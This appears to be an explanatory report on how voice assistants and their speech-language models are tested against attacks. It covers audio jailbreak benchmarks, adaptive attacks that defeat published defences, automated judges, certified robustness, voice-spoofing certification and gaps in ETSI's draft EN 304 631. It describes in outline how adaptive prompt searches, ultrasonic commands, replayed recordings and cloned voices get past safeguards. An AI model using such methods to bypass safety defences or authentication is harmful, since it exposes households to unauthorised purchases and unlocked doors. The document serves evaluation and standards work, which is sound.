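If no attack succeeds during testing, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about three divided by the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a successful attack. A perfect score in 300 trials is still compatible with a success rate of 1%, which would give an attacker with 50 independent tries about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

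This holds only if the trials are independent, and 300 recordings of the same ten requests are not independent trials. In Qian and Li's test with human speakers, three people each recorded 20 prompts. Qian and Li likewise decline to treat the 60 recordings as 60 independent samples, because the recordings share speakers and prompts.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack that the laboratory tried. If all 300 attempts used ordinary audible speech, the result gives no information about ultrasonic attacks. More trials with audible speech would lower the 1% bound but leave ultrasound untested.

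### Public benchmarks

Many testers take their attacks from a benchmark, a published set of test material with a scoring method. Peng and colleagues built theirs from 246 harmful requests, which they turned into more than 245,000 recordings using different voices, languages and attacks. When spoken without an attack, the requests got harmful answers 21.5% of the time, compared with 17.0% when typed. The strongest attack, AdvWave, succeeded 96.2% of the time. The best of five defences reduced the average success rate across all the attacks and the plain requests from 53.7% to 34.1%, but it also reduced the models' accuracy on spoken quiz questions by up to 6.3%.

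The benchmark's ranking of attacks partly reflects how many tries each one gets. One attack used a single version of each request and succeeded 42.3% of the time. Another used 40 persuasive rewordings and reached 90.4%, with a success counted if any rewording worked. The second may well be stronger, but these figures don't measure by how much.

Averages across models can also hide large effects. In tests by Peng and colleagues, an Australian accent raised the attack success rate against Spirit LM from 27% to 40%, and a British accent halved the rate against SALMONN. They conclude that accents hardly matter because the average barely moved, but a company choosing a model for Australian customers would want to know about the Spirit LM result.

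Other benchmarks cover different attacks. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025) supplies tools for editing recordings, and SACRED-Bench includes conversations between several speakers. Because these collections are public, developers can train a defence on the test itself. *AEGIS* (2026) avoids this by training its defence for audio language models on two benchmarks and testing it on a third. This method tests a defence against unfamiliar attacks, but not against an attacker who has studied it.

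Benchmarks can also become too easy. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) set aside two well-known collections because their undefended text models complied with only 0.7% and 2.2% of the requests. That left too few successful attacks to distinguish a good defence from a useless one.

### Attackers who adapt

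An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Computer security specialists have long assumed that attackers have this knowledge, but developers of defences for language models have often tested them against attacks written before the defences existed.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for text models, using methods tuned to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. In the automated attacks, software generated candidate prompts, scored how close each came to the goal and used the scores to produce better ones.

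A standard set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that relied on carefully arranged prompts, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against a model trained to resist injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four detectors that screened for attacks, the most resistant still failed 71% of the time. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people together beat every defence they faced. The automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of those tests.

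These figures show what a determined expert can do, and a typical criminal would be less successful. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power and sometimes let the attacker use a detector's confidence scores, which an outsider may not have. They deliberately did not measure how hard each defence was to break. But a burglar can buy the same model of smart speaker and practise on it at home, so a lockout on the victim's device limits only the final attempt.

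Bayoumi and colleagues tried to separate how much an attacker gains from learning from a model's replies and how much it gains from repeated tries. They gave an attacking language model ten tries per request against two small open text models. Against one of these, Qwen2.5-7B, with no defence, the success rate rose from 34.0% with a fixed set of prompts to 74.3%. Against their own layered defence, which hardens the prompt and checks the reply, it rose from 9.7% to 45.0%. They then repeated the attack on 100 requests while hiding the model's replies from the attacker. With no defence, the attack succeeded on 70 requests, compared with 72 when the attacker could read the replies. With the layered defence, it succeeded on 41, compared with 48. Most of the gain therefore came from having more tries.

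The fixed test also did not show the difference between two defences on the other model, Llama-3.1-8B. One defence added a reminder of the safety rules, and the other marked the user's message as data that the model should not obey. They scored about the same on the fixed prompts (8.0% and 7.0%), but an attacker given ten tries beat the first 16.3% of the time and the second 31.3%. A buyer who relied on the fixed test could therefore have chosen the weaker defence.

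There is less evidence for speech, but it points the same way. Chen, Wang and colleagues' detector for injected audio also caught fewer attacks once the attacks were adapted to it. Qian and Li's trial defence kept the attack success rate in single digits, but adaptive attacks raised it to the low teens. Feng and colleagues did not test attackers with access to the models' internals, so the 6.4% success rate they report against the defensive prompt may be well below what a skilled attacker would achieve.

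Some adaptive testing is cheap, at least for text, which partly answers a regulator's reasonable worry that it costs too much to require. Bayoumi and colleagues completed all eight of their full runs in about 165 hours on a single consumer graphics card, with a laptop to score the replies. Nasr and colleagues recommend also using skilled people, who cost more, and telling them how the defence works. Even then, a test that finds no successful attack can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

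### Deciding whether an attack worked

If an attack is meant to trigger a specific action, such as opening a door, the tester can check whether the action happened. Jailbreak tests are harder to score because someone has to decide whether each reply is harmful. When there are thousands of replies, testers usually use another language model to judge them.

Researchers often check automated judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Feng and colleagues' judge scored 0.858 against human labels for harmful answers and 0.813 for refusals. Peng and colleagues report 0.97, based on 180 replies. Qian and Li's panel of three automated judges scored 0.76 against the majority view of three people. On a related measure, agreement among those three people was only 0.78, and 0.68 on misinformation. Some of the error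 therefore comes from unclear definitions of harm, which a better judge would not fix.

A judge can overstate or understate an attack's success rate. The judge in the experiment by Chen, Kim and colleagues understated it, and the plausible range after correction was 83% to 95%. The researchers used different judges for different parts of the study and did not pool the scores. A regulator comparing two products should also avoid mixing scores from different judges, since a stricter judge can make one assistant look safer.

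Repeated tries make a false alarm more likely. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1.7% of harmless replies. If an attacker makes 20 tries and every reply is harmless, the judge will still report at least one success with probability 1 − 0.983^20, about 29%, assuming that its errors are independent. An automated attack that uses the judge's verdicts to improve can also end up exploiting the judge's errors instead of getting harmful replies from the assistant. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason. A test laboratory can do the same, because it needs to check only the one reply counted as a success for each request.

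Testers can avoid relying on judges by choosing outcomes that a machine can record. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) includes an attack that silences a voice agent. The attack succeeds if the agent is active for less than 5% of a ten-second period. Whether an attack makes a payment or opens a lock is just as easy to record, and matters more to the assistant's owner than most requests on a jailbreak benchmark.

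### Files and rooms

Testing a model by feeding it audio files directly is quick and repeatable, but it leaves out the effects of the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) found that most earlier work had tested only files. A timing error of less than a millisecond can spoil attacks that rely on very small changes to a recording. Replayed recordings and cloned voices survive playback better.

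Shamsaie and Modarressi measured how much room acoustics weaken an attack that makes a voice agent give a response of the attacker's choosing. The attacker knew the model's internals and hid the changes to the audio beneath the speech, at levels that people should not notice. The attack worked 91.7% of the time on audio files, 52.8% in a simulated small room and 46.3% in a simulated medium room. Adding background chatter to the medium room reduced the rate to 29.4%. The rooms were software models of echoes, so real loudspeakers and microphones might reduce the rate further.

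Physical tests are still small in scale. Qian and Li played their recordings from a smartphone a metre away in a quiet room and found that fewer attacks worked than when they used the audio files directly, but they don't report counts. Liu and colleagues varied the distance and angle of an attacker who plays instructions while the user is talking. Attacks generally succeeded less often at greater distances, but some still worked across the range they tested.

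File tests can underestimate a product's vulnerability. An ultrasonic command becomes ordinary speech only inside the microphone, so a test that bypasses the microphone can't detect that weakness. Files are good for screening large numbers of attacks cheaply, but a claim about a finished product needs an over-the-air test.

Such a test also needs a control, like the unaltered recordings in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*. Tests of refusals need one too, because an assistant that can't make out a harmful request over the echo will appear to have resisted it.

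### Mathematical guarantees

Unlike testing, certified robustness can prove that no attack within a stated limit will change the system's decision. The usual method for large models is randomised smoothing, in which the system makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and takes the most common decision. If nearly all the copies produce the same decision, a small deliberate change to the input can't overturn it.

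*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the formula for the size of change that the certificate covers:

*r* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ is a lower bound on how often the most common decision occurs, and *p*₂ is an upper bound on how often the second most common one does. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

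Shamsaie and Modarressi applied the method to a voice agent, with σ = 0.25 and 1,000 noisy copies. They set *p*₂ to 1 − *p*₁, which simplifies the formula to *r* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*₁). Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the reasoning used above for 300 clean trials lets us conclude, with 99.9% confidence, only that the true rate of agreement exceeds 99.31%. The largest possible radius is therefore 0.25 × 2.463, or about 0.616. Shamsaie and Modarressi certified 47.0% of the agent's decisions at a radius of 0.5.

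That radius is hard to interpret as sound because the researchers added the noise to the model's embeddings rather than to the recording. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) explains that a certificate applies to whatever the noise was added to, so equal radii in two systems can mean different things. Shamsaie and Modarressi estimate that their maximum radius corresponds to changes about 26 decibels below the level at which a listener might start to notice them. The weakest attacks they tested were 20 decibels below that level, or about twice the amplitude of those changes, so the certificate covered none of their attacks.

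The certified version also has to process 1,000 noisy copies for each decision, which would be slow and take a lot of computing power in a smart speaker. For everyday use, the researchers designed a second version that runs only once per decision but has no certificate. It reduced the success rate of the response-hijacking attack on files from 91.7% to 8.3%, even though the attackers knew about the defence. That is a good result, but it comes from a test and is not a guarantee. A company that advertised "certified robustness" alongside the 8.3% would be combining the properties of two different systems.

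The certificate's guarantee is also narrower than it sounds. It ensures that the decision stays the same, not that it is correct. In this experiment, the decision was which of nine broad categories the agent's response belonged to, so the words could still change within a category. The proof covers only small additions to an existing input. Rephrasing a request or putting it inside a story is far outside that limit. The proof also doesn't cover a burglar who says "unlock the front door", since that command is not an altered version of anything the owner said.

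## How is voice recognition of a speaker tested against recordings and imitations?

A voice check decides whether a speaker is who they claim to be. Tests for voice checks are more mature than tests for any other part of a speech assistant. An international standard defines how to measure spoofing, accredited laboratories test products, and researchers have competed to detect fake speech since 2015. ETSI's draft standard for home assistants sets strict error limits for voice checks but includes few of these testing practices.

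### Scores and thresholds

To set up a voice check, the owner records a few phrases, and a model turns them into a list of numbers that represents the voice. This list is the stored profile. When someone speaks later, the model makes a second list and scores how similar the two are. A common score is the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (*p* · *v*) / (|*p*| × |*v*|)

Here *p* is the profile and *v* is the new voice. The check accepts the speaker if the score reaches a threshold.

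The false acceptance rate is the share of attempts by other people that the check wrongly accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of the owner's attempts that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Suppose the owner's scores average 0.70 and strangers' scores average 0.20, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. At a threshold of 0.45, both error rates are about 0.6%. Raising the threshold to 0.572 reduces the false acceptance rate to 0.01% but increases the false rejection rate to 10%.

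Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the rates of false acceptance and false rejection are equal. In *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026), a combination of speaker models had an equal error rate of 2.25% on SpoofCeleb, a collection of real and synthetic speech. If its scores followed bell curves like those above, a threshold that accepted 1 stranger in 10,000 would reject the owner about 39% of the time. This is only a rough estimate because real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, but it shows that a low equal error rate doesn't guarantee that a check will be usable at a strict threshold.

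### Strangers and spoofers

The false acceptance rate normally measures how often a system accepts ordinary impostors, who speak in their own voices. A spoofer instead plays a recording of the owner or uses a cloned voice. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies sign-in technology, says in its test rules, *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), that the false acceptance rate gives no information about how a product would behave under a dedicated attack.

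In the example above, suppose clones of the owner's voice score 0.65 on average, with the same spread. The threshold that accepts 1 stranger in 10,000 would accept 78% of the clones. Raising the threshold until it accepted only 7% of clones would make it reject the owner 84% of the time. Designers therefore add a separate detector for signs of playback or synthesis, and the speaker has to pass both checks.

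### What an accredited laboratory does

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers the testing and reporting of presentation attacks, in which someone presents a fake to the sensor, which for a voice check is the microphone. The standard's main measure for a complete system is the share of attempts with one type of fake that the system accepts. Each type gets its own figure because an average could hide a weakness to one of them. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), from a commercial test laboratory, lists voice among the standard's subjects, alongside faces, fingerprints, irises and palms. It also describes a measure of how often the system fails to respond to a real person, since a detector that responded to nobody would otherwise look secure.

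The ISO/IEC standard leaves pass marks to certification schemes. The FIDO Alliance runs one such scheme. It accredits laboratories to test products and issues the certificates itself. The laboratory recruits 15 people and makes 14 types of fake of each person. It tries each fake ten times, which gives 150 attempts per type. For the lower grades, a product may accept at most 22 of the 150 attempts (15%) with any one type. For the higher grades, the limit is 10 (7%).

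Six of the 14 types must be easy to make. For voice, these are recordings of the person saying anything, replayed on ordinary equipment, and each make of recorder or loudspeaker counts as a separate type. The other eight, which take more skill or better material, include recordings of the exact passphrase, phrases spliced together from other speech, and voice clones made with cheap, readily available software.

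The scheme does not test the most difficult attacks, such as clones that an expert makes from long, high-quality recordings. The rules describe the software for these attacks as built on speech from many people and then tuned to one person. Many cheap cloning tools now work that way, so tested and untested attacks have become hard to distinguish. The alliance expects to revise its categories as knowledge of the attacks spreads.

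Some of the rules would be worth copying elsewhere. The maker chooses the threshold, but the laboratory must use the same one to measure spoofing, false acceptances and false rejections, so the maker can't choose a strict setting for the spoofing test and a convenient one for everyday use. The laboratory must also check that each fake is good enough, for example by trying it on a system with no spoofing detection. Otherwise, a product could pass because the fakes were poor.

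The laboratory must tailor four of the eight harder types to the product, which adds some of the adaptive testing that many studies of language models lack. It must also give the maker its recipes and materials well before the test. This is fair to makers, who might otherwise dispute the result, but it lets them tune a detector to the particular fakes it will face.

The spoofing limits are much looser than the limits on false acceptances. A 7% limit is 700 times as high as 1 in 10,000. It also applies only to the measured rate, so a product that passes after accepting 10 fakes out of 150 could have a true rate as high as 11%, even if the attempts were independent. The alliance requires the products it certifies for sign-in to limit the number of tries. Its example is a product that allows five tries before switching to another method, such as a PIN. A spoofer with five independent tries would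 get in about 30% of the time if each had a 7% chance of success, and about 56% of the time if each had a 15% chance.

The people in the test also differ from those in a typical household. None of them is under 18, and the rules advise against including identical twins. At home, the most likely impostor may be a child, like the girl who ordered roughly $300 worth of goods on her mother's Amazon account.

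### Voice generators that the detector has never met

Makers know in advance which fakes a FIDO laboratory will use, whereas the ASVspoof challenges test detectors on attacks that were not in the training data. *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025), a report by one entrant, describes the series as community-led and warns that detectors tend to learn the peculiarities of their training examples.

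*Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) describes the latest collection, ASVspoof 5. One track tests only whether a system can recognise fake speech. The other tests a complete voice check, which should accept the owner and reject both strangers and fakes. The fakes in the training data come from eight text-to-speech systems. The evaluation data has 16 further attacks, which include voice conversion (making one person's speech sound like another's) and adversarial audio. The organisers also compressed real and fake speech with software like that used for phone calls and audio storage.

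Researchers score the complete voice check with a weighted cost:

cost = *a* × (share of owner attempts rejected) + *b* × (share of strangers accepted) + *c* × (share of fakes accepted)

The weights reflect how common and how serious each error is. Researchers usually scale the result so that 0 is perfect and a system that made the same decision for everyone would score 1.

A detector can perform much worse on unfamiliar material, as the ensemble tested on SpoofCeleb shows. On SpoofCeleb, which also supplied its training data, its spoofing detector had an equal error rate of 0.16%, and the complete system's cost was 0.0375. The cost rose to 0.40 on ASVspoof 5 and 0.32 on a 2022 collection. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* attributes the increase to unseen attacks and the change of material. The cost also includes mistakes about who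 is speaking, so the fakes may account for only part of the increase.

Training on the collection's own material helps a great deal. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports a detection cost of 0.092 on ASVspoof 5. That would have placed second among challenge entries that could use outside data or pretrained models, and ahead of every entry that could not. The researchers had trained the system with all seven compression methods in the evaluation data, though not with the attacks. Developers of a commercial product will not know in advance which compression methods their attackers' audio will pass through.

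The 0.092 is also a minimum, calculated at the threshold that works best on the test data. In FIDO testing, the maker has to set the threshold beforehand, as it would for a product on sale, and will generally get a worse result. More importantly for smart speakers, ASVspoof 5 does not test recordings replayed through a loudspeaker, although some earlier challenges did. A burglar could play a phone recording of the owner without any cloning software, so a good score on ASVspoof 5 is little evidence that a smart speaker would resist the simplest attack.

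### The limits in the European draft

ETSI's draft standard for home assistants, EN 304 631, sets out four levels of authentication strength in Annex E.1. For voice checks and other biometrics, each level limits both error rates. The last column of this table, which is not part of the draft, shows how many attempts by strangers, with no false acceptances, would demonstrate with 95% confidence that a system meets the false-acceptance limit.

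| Level | Maximum false acceptance rate | Maximum false rejection rate | Error-free attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | about 30,000 |
| Normal | 1 in 20,000 | 10% | about 60,000 |
| Enhanced | 1 in 20,000 | 3% | about 60,000 |
| Strong | 1 in 100,000 | 3% | about 300,000 |

The calculation is the same as for attacks that never succeed. For Basic, solving (1 − 0.0001)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 29,956 independent attempts with no false acceptances. With one false acceptance, the number needed rises to about 47,000. Even Basic therefore needs a large test, though the draft never requires Strong.

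The FIDO Alliance has laboratories record each person and use software to compare the recordings with everyone else's profiles, so nobody has to speak 30,000 times. With 245 people there are 245 × 244 / 2 = 29,890 pairs, about the 30,000 needed to test for an error rate of 1 in 10,000. For 1 in 100,000, the alliance's figure is 775 people. The comparisons are not fully independent, since one person with a very typical voice could match many others.

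The alliance itself settles for 80% confidence, which means that a product exactly at the limit has about a one-in-five chance of passing. Its cheaper grades use only 25 people, enough to test for 1 in 100, and rely on the maker's own data for 1 in 10,000. (One clause does apply the 1-in-10,000 limit to a grade with 25 people, but this is probably a mistake, because 25 people give only 300 pairs.)

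Under ETSI's draft, the tester must "determine the FAR value" (the false acceptance rate) and compare it with the limit, but the draft doesn't specify how many speakers or attempts to test, or what level of confidence is required. A tester who tried 100 strangers and saw no false acceptances would measure a rate of zero and could pass the product, even though the true rate might be 3%, which is 300 times the Basic limit.

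The draft bases its limits on ETSI's *Biometric Authentication Protection Profile Module* (2023), a specification for consumer mobile devices. A stranger usually has to get hold of a phone before trying to unlock it, but can speak to a smart speaker from across the room or through a window, so the number of tries matters at least as much for a speaker. At Basic, Annex E.1 requires that an attacker who guesses PINs for a whole day have no more than a 1% chance of success, but the clauses on biometrics have no such rule. If a speaker accepted one try every three seconds, an attacker could play it recordings of 28,800 different strangers in a day. With a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability that at least one would succeed is 94%, assuming the tries are independent. The family would probably notice the attack unless they were on holiday.

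The draft also sets no limit on how many spoofing attempts may succeed. It does limit false acceptances, in which the check wrongly accepts an "unknown entity", and this definition could arguably include a burglar playing a recording. But the test for this limit does not require the tester to play one, and the draft does not list ISO/IEC 30107-3 among its references. A voice check with no spoofing detection could therefore meet the limit on false acceptances.

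### Does the replay clause cover a recording played aloud?

Clause E.1.1.15 of the draft appears to fill this gap. It requires protection against an attacker who intercepts and retransmits "valid transmissions" between the assistant and someone else. The clause applies only from the Normal level upward, so a voice check at the Basic level is exempt. At the higher levels, whether the clause covers recordings of the owner depends on whether the owner's speech counts as a transmission.

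The draft can reasonably be read as covering replayed speech. It lists a microphone as a user interface, and its definition of local communication is broad enough to include speech from across a room. Someone who records the owner saying "unlock the front door" and plays it back has, in ordinary language, intercepted a message and sent it again.

As written, however, the test procedure covers only intercepted digital messages. The tester documents the communication protocols, places a capture tool between the assistant and its "communication partner", records a message and sends it again while imitating that partner. The product passes if it does not accept the retransmitted data, which the draft defines as information in digital form. The tester does not have to play a recording through a loudspeaker, so a product could pass even if it unlocks the door for any recording of its owner's voice.

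Even the broader reading would leave out cloned voices. When a clone says a sentence that the owner has never said, the attacker has not retransmitted anything. To cover both recordings and clones, ETSI would need to add a spoofing test that plays them aloud, and a limit on how many the product may accept.

The draft allows a product to reach Normal by combining two kinds of evidence that each meet Basic, such as a voice and a PIN. But if the owner speaks the PIN, a single recording captures both, which weakens the protection the PIN adds. Typing the PIN on a phone would avoid this but would be slightly less convenient.

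### What other tests can borrow

A voice check has one right answer, because the speaker either is or is not the owner. The laboratory knows the answer before each attempt, so software can score 30,000 comparisons without human judgment. The FIDO Alliance requires laboratories to log the expected and actual outcomes of every attempt. Testers could do the same when checking whether an assistant unlocks a door or makes a payment. Independent laboratories, fixed settings and a separate pass mark for each type of attack would work well for these tests.

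The expected outcome of an open-ended conversation is often unclear. If a user asks how much of a medicine is dangerous, one expert might want the assistant to answer so that the user can avoid an overdose, while another might want it to refuse. Two accredited laboratories could carefully follow the same procedure and reach different verdicts because they disagree about what is harmful. Accreditation can show that a laboratory is competent and impartial, but someone else has to decide what the assistant should have said.

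Large samples are also harder to produce for jailbreak tests. Recordings of 245 people can be paired to give nearly 30,000 useful comparisons, but jailbreaks can't be paired in this way, so the tester has to write or generate each new attack and then judge the reply. There are also far more ways to word a request than to fake a voice, and voice checks are already poor at detecting unfamiliar fakes. A certificate modelled on FIDO's could reasonably state how often an assistant opened the door for specified types of recording and clone, but one stating that the assistant gives no harmful answers would be much harder to justify.

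## What do the standards for voice-controlled devices require?

ETSI has written two documents for voice assistants in the home. The first, from 2024, adapts ETSI's general security rules for connected consumer devices to products with voice control. The second is the July 2026 draft that sets error limits for voice checks. This draft covers the whole product, from the microphone to the company's servers, and includes pass-or-fail tests. Its rules on who may use a dangerous function would stop many of the attacks described so far, but its tests barely cover whether sound can deceive the assistant.

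### The 2024 specification

ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things; Requirements for Smart Voice-Controlled Devices* (2024) is a technical specification that builds on ETSI's baseline requirements for consumer devices. The baseline applies in full unless the specification changes it. The specification can turn a recommendation into a requirement, clarify or extend a provision, replace or exclude one that doesn't suit voice devices, or add a new one. It does not cover industrial products or assistants built into vehicles.

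Many of the changes from the baseline are modest. Makers have to offer automatic updates, which the baseline only recommends. Codes for pairing a speaker with a phone count as passwords. A maker that doesn't follow a recommendation has to record its reasons.

According to the specification, voice control "expands the attack surface", but its requirements still follow the baseline closely, including the rule on guessing attacks. Under that rule, a device must make it impracticable to break its authentication by trying many passwords or codes "via network interfaces". An attacker guesses a spoken PIN through the microphone, so the rule does not clearly cover the repeated guessing that Alexa's purchase PIN allowed in 2020.

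Clauses 5.13 and 7.13 are both headed "Validate input data". Clause 5.13 is for changes to the baseline's rules on checking input, and clause 7.13 is for new rules specific to voice devices. Each is less than a page long, which leaves little room for a method of testing speech. Makers can use a form in an annex to report how they have implemented the provisions.

### What the European draft covers

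ETSI's July 2026 draft, EN 304 631, applies to products that connect to the internet and respond to spoken or written natural-language requests by providing services or controlling devices in the home. It covers smart speakers and standalone software assistants, but it covers assistants in cars and call centres only if they also control devices in a home. The draft does not list the 2024 specification among its references.

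The product includes its phone app and, typically, the maker's cloud software. Including the cloud software matters because the language model that interprets a request often runs on a server. The draft does not cover devices in places intended for public access, so it would at least partly exclude a smart speaker in a hotel lobby.

The draft's security requirements for a function depend on how much harm the function could do, how a request reaches it, and where the device that receives the request is located.

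### How much harm can a request do?

The draft assigns impact classes of Low, Medium or High. Its strictest access rules apply to any "function whose use can cause harm", including those that could affect people's safety or privacy, disrupt other devices, or reveal confidential data.

The class of a function that presents data depends on how confidential the data is. Public information is Low, a personal calendar is Medium and health data is High. A function that operates another device takes its class from the function it controls, so a voice command to unlock a door gets the same class as the lock's own unlocking function.

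The draft does not give unlocking a fixed class. Its guidance explains how to classify data, time-sensitive functions and tampering, but has no separate criteria for functions whose use can cause harm. Under the guidance on tampering, "significant or even irreversible impact" on users is High. A burglary fits that description, so High is the natural class for unlocking a front door, although a maker might argue for Medium, which covers "serious impact". The lock itself falls under a companion draft, EN 304 632. *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home products with security functionalities*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes that draft as covering smart door locks, cameras and alarms.

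The definition of a harmful function mentions safety and privacy but not financial loss. A spoken order that sends the customer's contact details would be rated Medium because those details are rated Medium. The price makes no difference, so a $300 order could get the same rating as a $3 one.

### Taking "unlock the door" through the tables

The maker first has to classify the spoken command to find the required level of authentication. Clause 3.1.8 lists the microphone as a physical human interface, along with keypads and touchscreens. Under clause 3.1.3, a command spoken from across a room is local communication, not the "strict local" communication that a keypad involves.

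The tables have a row for local communication through a physical human interface. This row is probably meant for speech or gestures, although clause 4.3.3 calls its communication types "digital" and speech is not digital.

The last step is to classify the device's surroundings. Clause 4.3 of the draft covers places where the user or trusted people fully control physical access, such as a private house or apartment; places where they partly control it, such as a shared area in an apartment building; and mobile use, as with a phone.

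These classifications give the following minimum levels of authentication for spoken requests. The last row assumes that unlocking is High.

| Spoken request | Impact class | Speaker in a house | Speaker in a shared hall | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What's the weather?" | Low | None | Basic | Basic |
| "What's on my calendar?" | Medium | Basic | Normal | Normal |
| "What was my last blood pressure reading?" | High | Normal | Enhanced | Enhanced |
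| "Unlock the door" | High | Normal | Enhanced | Enhanced |

Access control enforces rules about who may do what. The product needs it wherever a separate table shows a level.

For a door, Normal is a meaningful requirement. A PIN reaches it only if an attacker who keeps guessing for a month has at most a 0.1% chance of success. With a four-digit PIN, that allows ten guesses a month. The draft gives the example of a device that locks for an hour after three wrong PINs, at three seconds per try. An attacker could make about 72 guesses a day, for a 0.7% chance of success, which is within the 1% limit for Basic. Over a month, the chance rises to about 22%, far above the limit for Normal. (The clause for Normal refers to Enhanced, apparently by mistake, but the matching test applies these figures to Normal.)

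On a phone, the same command requires Enhanced, which limits the chance of success to 1 in 100,000 over a year. A four-digit PIN can't meet that on its own, because even a single guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

The draft partly accounts for a voice interface being easier to reach than a keypad. In a house, a Medium function requires Basic authentication when used by voice but none when used by keypad. High functions require Normal authentication in both cases. The term "fully controlled" also refers only to physical access to the device, so a smart speaker beside an open ground-floor window is still in a fully controlled environment, even though anyone on the pavement can talk to it.

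If there are several ways to trigger a function, each has to meet its own level. A request to unlock the door that arrives over the internet needs the Enhanced level, and this arguably includes a recording that a smart speaker forwards to its maker's server. The smart speaker could meet that requirement with a cryptographic key. Like the account token in Amazon's system, the key would not identify the person speaking, so the check at the microphone would still matter.

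Clause 5.6.2 may also leave a loophole, because it requires authentication only where the maker's policy restricts permissions. A note allows a product that doesn't need separate user roles to give "the user" every necessary permission, and the draft defines a user as any person who directly interacts with the assistant. That would include a neighbour shouting through the door. Clause 5.4.1 closes most of the loophole by requiring authentication in the default settings, whether or not the maker's policy restricts permissions. The test for this clause implies that owners can still choose a weaker setting if they explicitly confirm it.

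The table can also be too strict. Recording speech is itself a function, and it is rated Medium because private audio is rated Medium. Read literally, the draft would therefore require at least Basic authentication before a smart speaker recorded anyone, even to answer a question about the weather. If the speaker authenticated people by voice, it would have to record them before it could check whether it was allowed to. ETSI probably did not intend this, and an exception for requests with harmless results would fix it.

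### Muting and logs

The draft requires a way to stop audio and video capture, such as a switch that disconnects the microphone. Once capture is off, only a physical control on the device may turn it back on, so an attacker who has taken over the phone app can't secretly switch the microphone back on.

The ETSI draft gives a button as its example of a physical control, but its definition of a physical human interface includes microphones. A device with a muted camera and a live microphone could therefore arguably comply even if it accepted a spoken command to turn the camera on. Someone could then use a hidden voice command to start filming. ETSI could prevent this by requiring a control that the user has to touch.

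Muting blocks every attack through the microphone, but it also stops the owner from using the assistant by voice. When the microphone isn't muted, the device has to show a light or make a sound if it processes audio beyond listening for its trigger. This could alert someone in the room to an ultrasonic command they couldn't hear, but it wouldn't help if the house were empty.

Logs help after an attack, and what a product must record depends on the highest impact class among its functions. Many assistants will probably be in the High class even if they don't control a lock, because changing permissions is a High function. Products in this class must record every authentication attempt, every attempt to use a function, and each time they capture, transmit or store audio. Each entry needs a real-time timestamp.

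Users must be able to see the log entries that affect their privacy. The draft's example is an overview of every voice command the assistant has processed. An owner who found the door open could check whether the assistant had received a command at three in the morning. This partly addresses the concern that spoken attacks leave no trace. But the log doesn't have to include the recording or the words, so a hidden command might look the same as an ordinary one.

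The log may also cover only a short period. A High product can delete an entry after 28 days, after it has made 1,000 further entries, or after it has warned the user. If each request creates five entries, a household that makes 20 requests a day would generate 1,000 entries in ten days. Users can turn logging off.

### What a PASS means

Clause 6 has a test for each requirement. For each test, it lists the documents and equipment the tester needs, the steps to follow, the conditions for a PASS and the evidence to keep. Anything that does not meet the conditions is a FAIL. In some tests, the assessor only checks documents. For example, to show that an assistant grants no unnecessary permissions, the maker lists and justifies each permission.

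The access control test is more demanding. The maker lists every function that can cause harm and each way to trigger it. The tester looks for functions missing from the list, then tries to use the listed ones without permission and to gain permissions beyond those granted. For example, the tester could ask the speaker to unlock the front door without giving the PIN.

Clause 6.1 requires test steps that would produce the same verdict when repeated. This is a sensible aim for conventional software, which normally rejects a wrong PIN every time, but it is harder to achieve when a language model controls what the device does, because the same attack may work on some tries and fail on others. The tests for access control and input checks don't specify how many attempts to make. If an attack works one time in ten, a tester who tries it once has a 90% chance of missing it.

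### Does the draft cover deceptive sound?

Annex B of the draft has a table of threats with 19 rows (numbered 1 to 20, with no row 11), and it marks every threat as reduced to an acceptable level. The threats include tampering with stored data, disclosure of confidential data, power cuts and overloaded connections. The table does not list adversarial audio or prompt injection by name.

That alone does not prove there is a gap, because the rows are broad. Row 17, for example, covers an attacker who exploits "an implementation vulnerability", and its countermeasures include two rules on input.

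Clause 5.12.1 requires the assistant to validate external data by rejecting anything that does not match an accepted pattern. Its example is an email address field that rejects text in any other format. Where validation can't prevent an incident, clause 5.12.2 requires the assistant to sanitise the input by removing or altering the dangerous parts. Its example is removing database commands from text before a database receives it.

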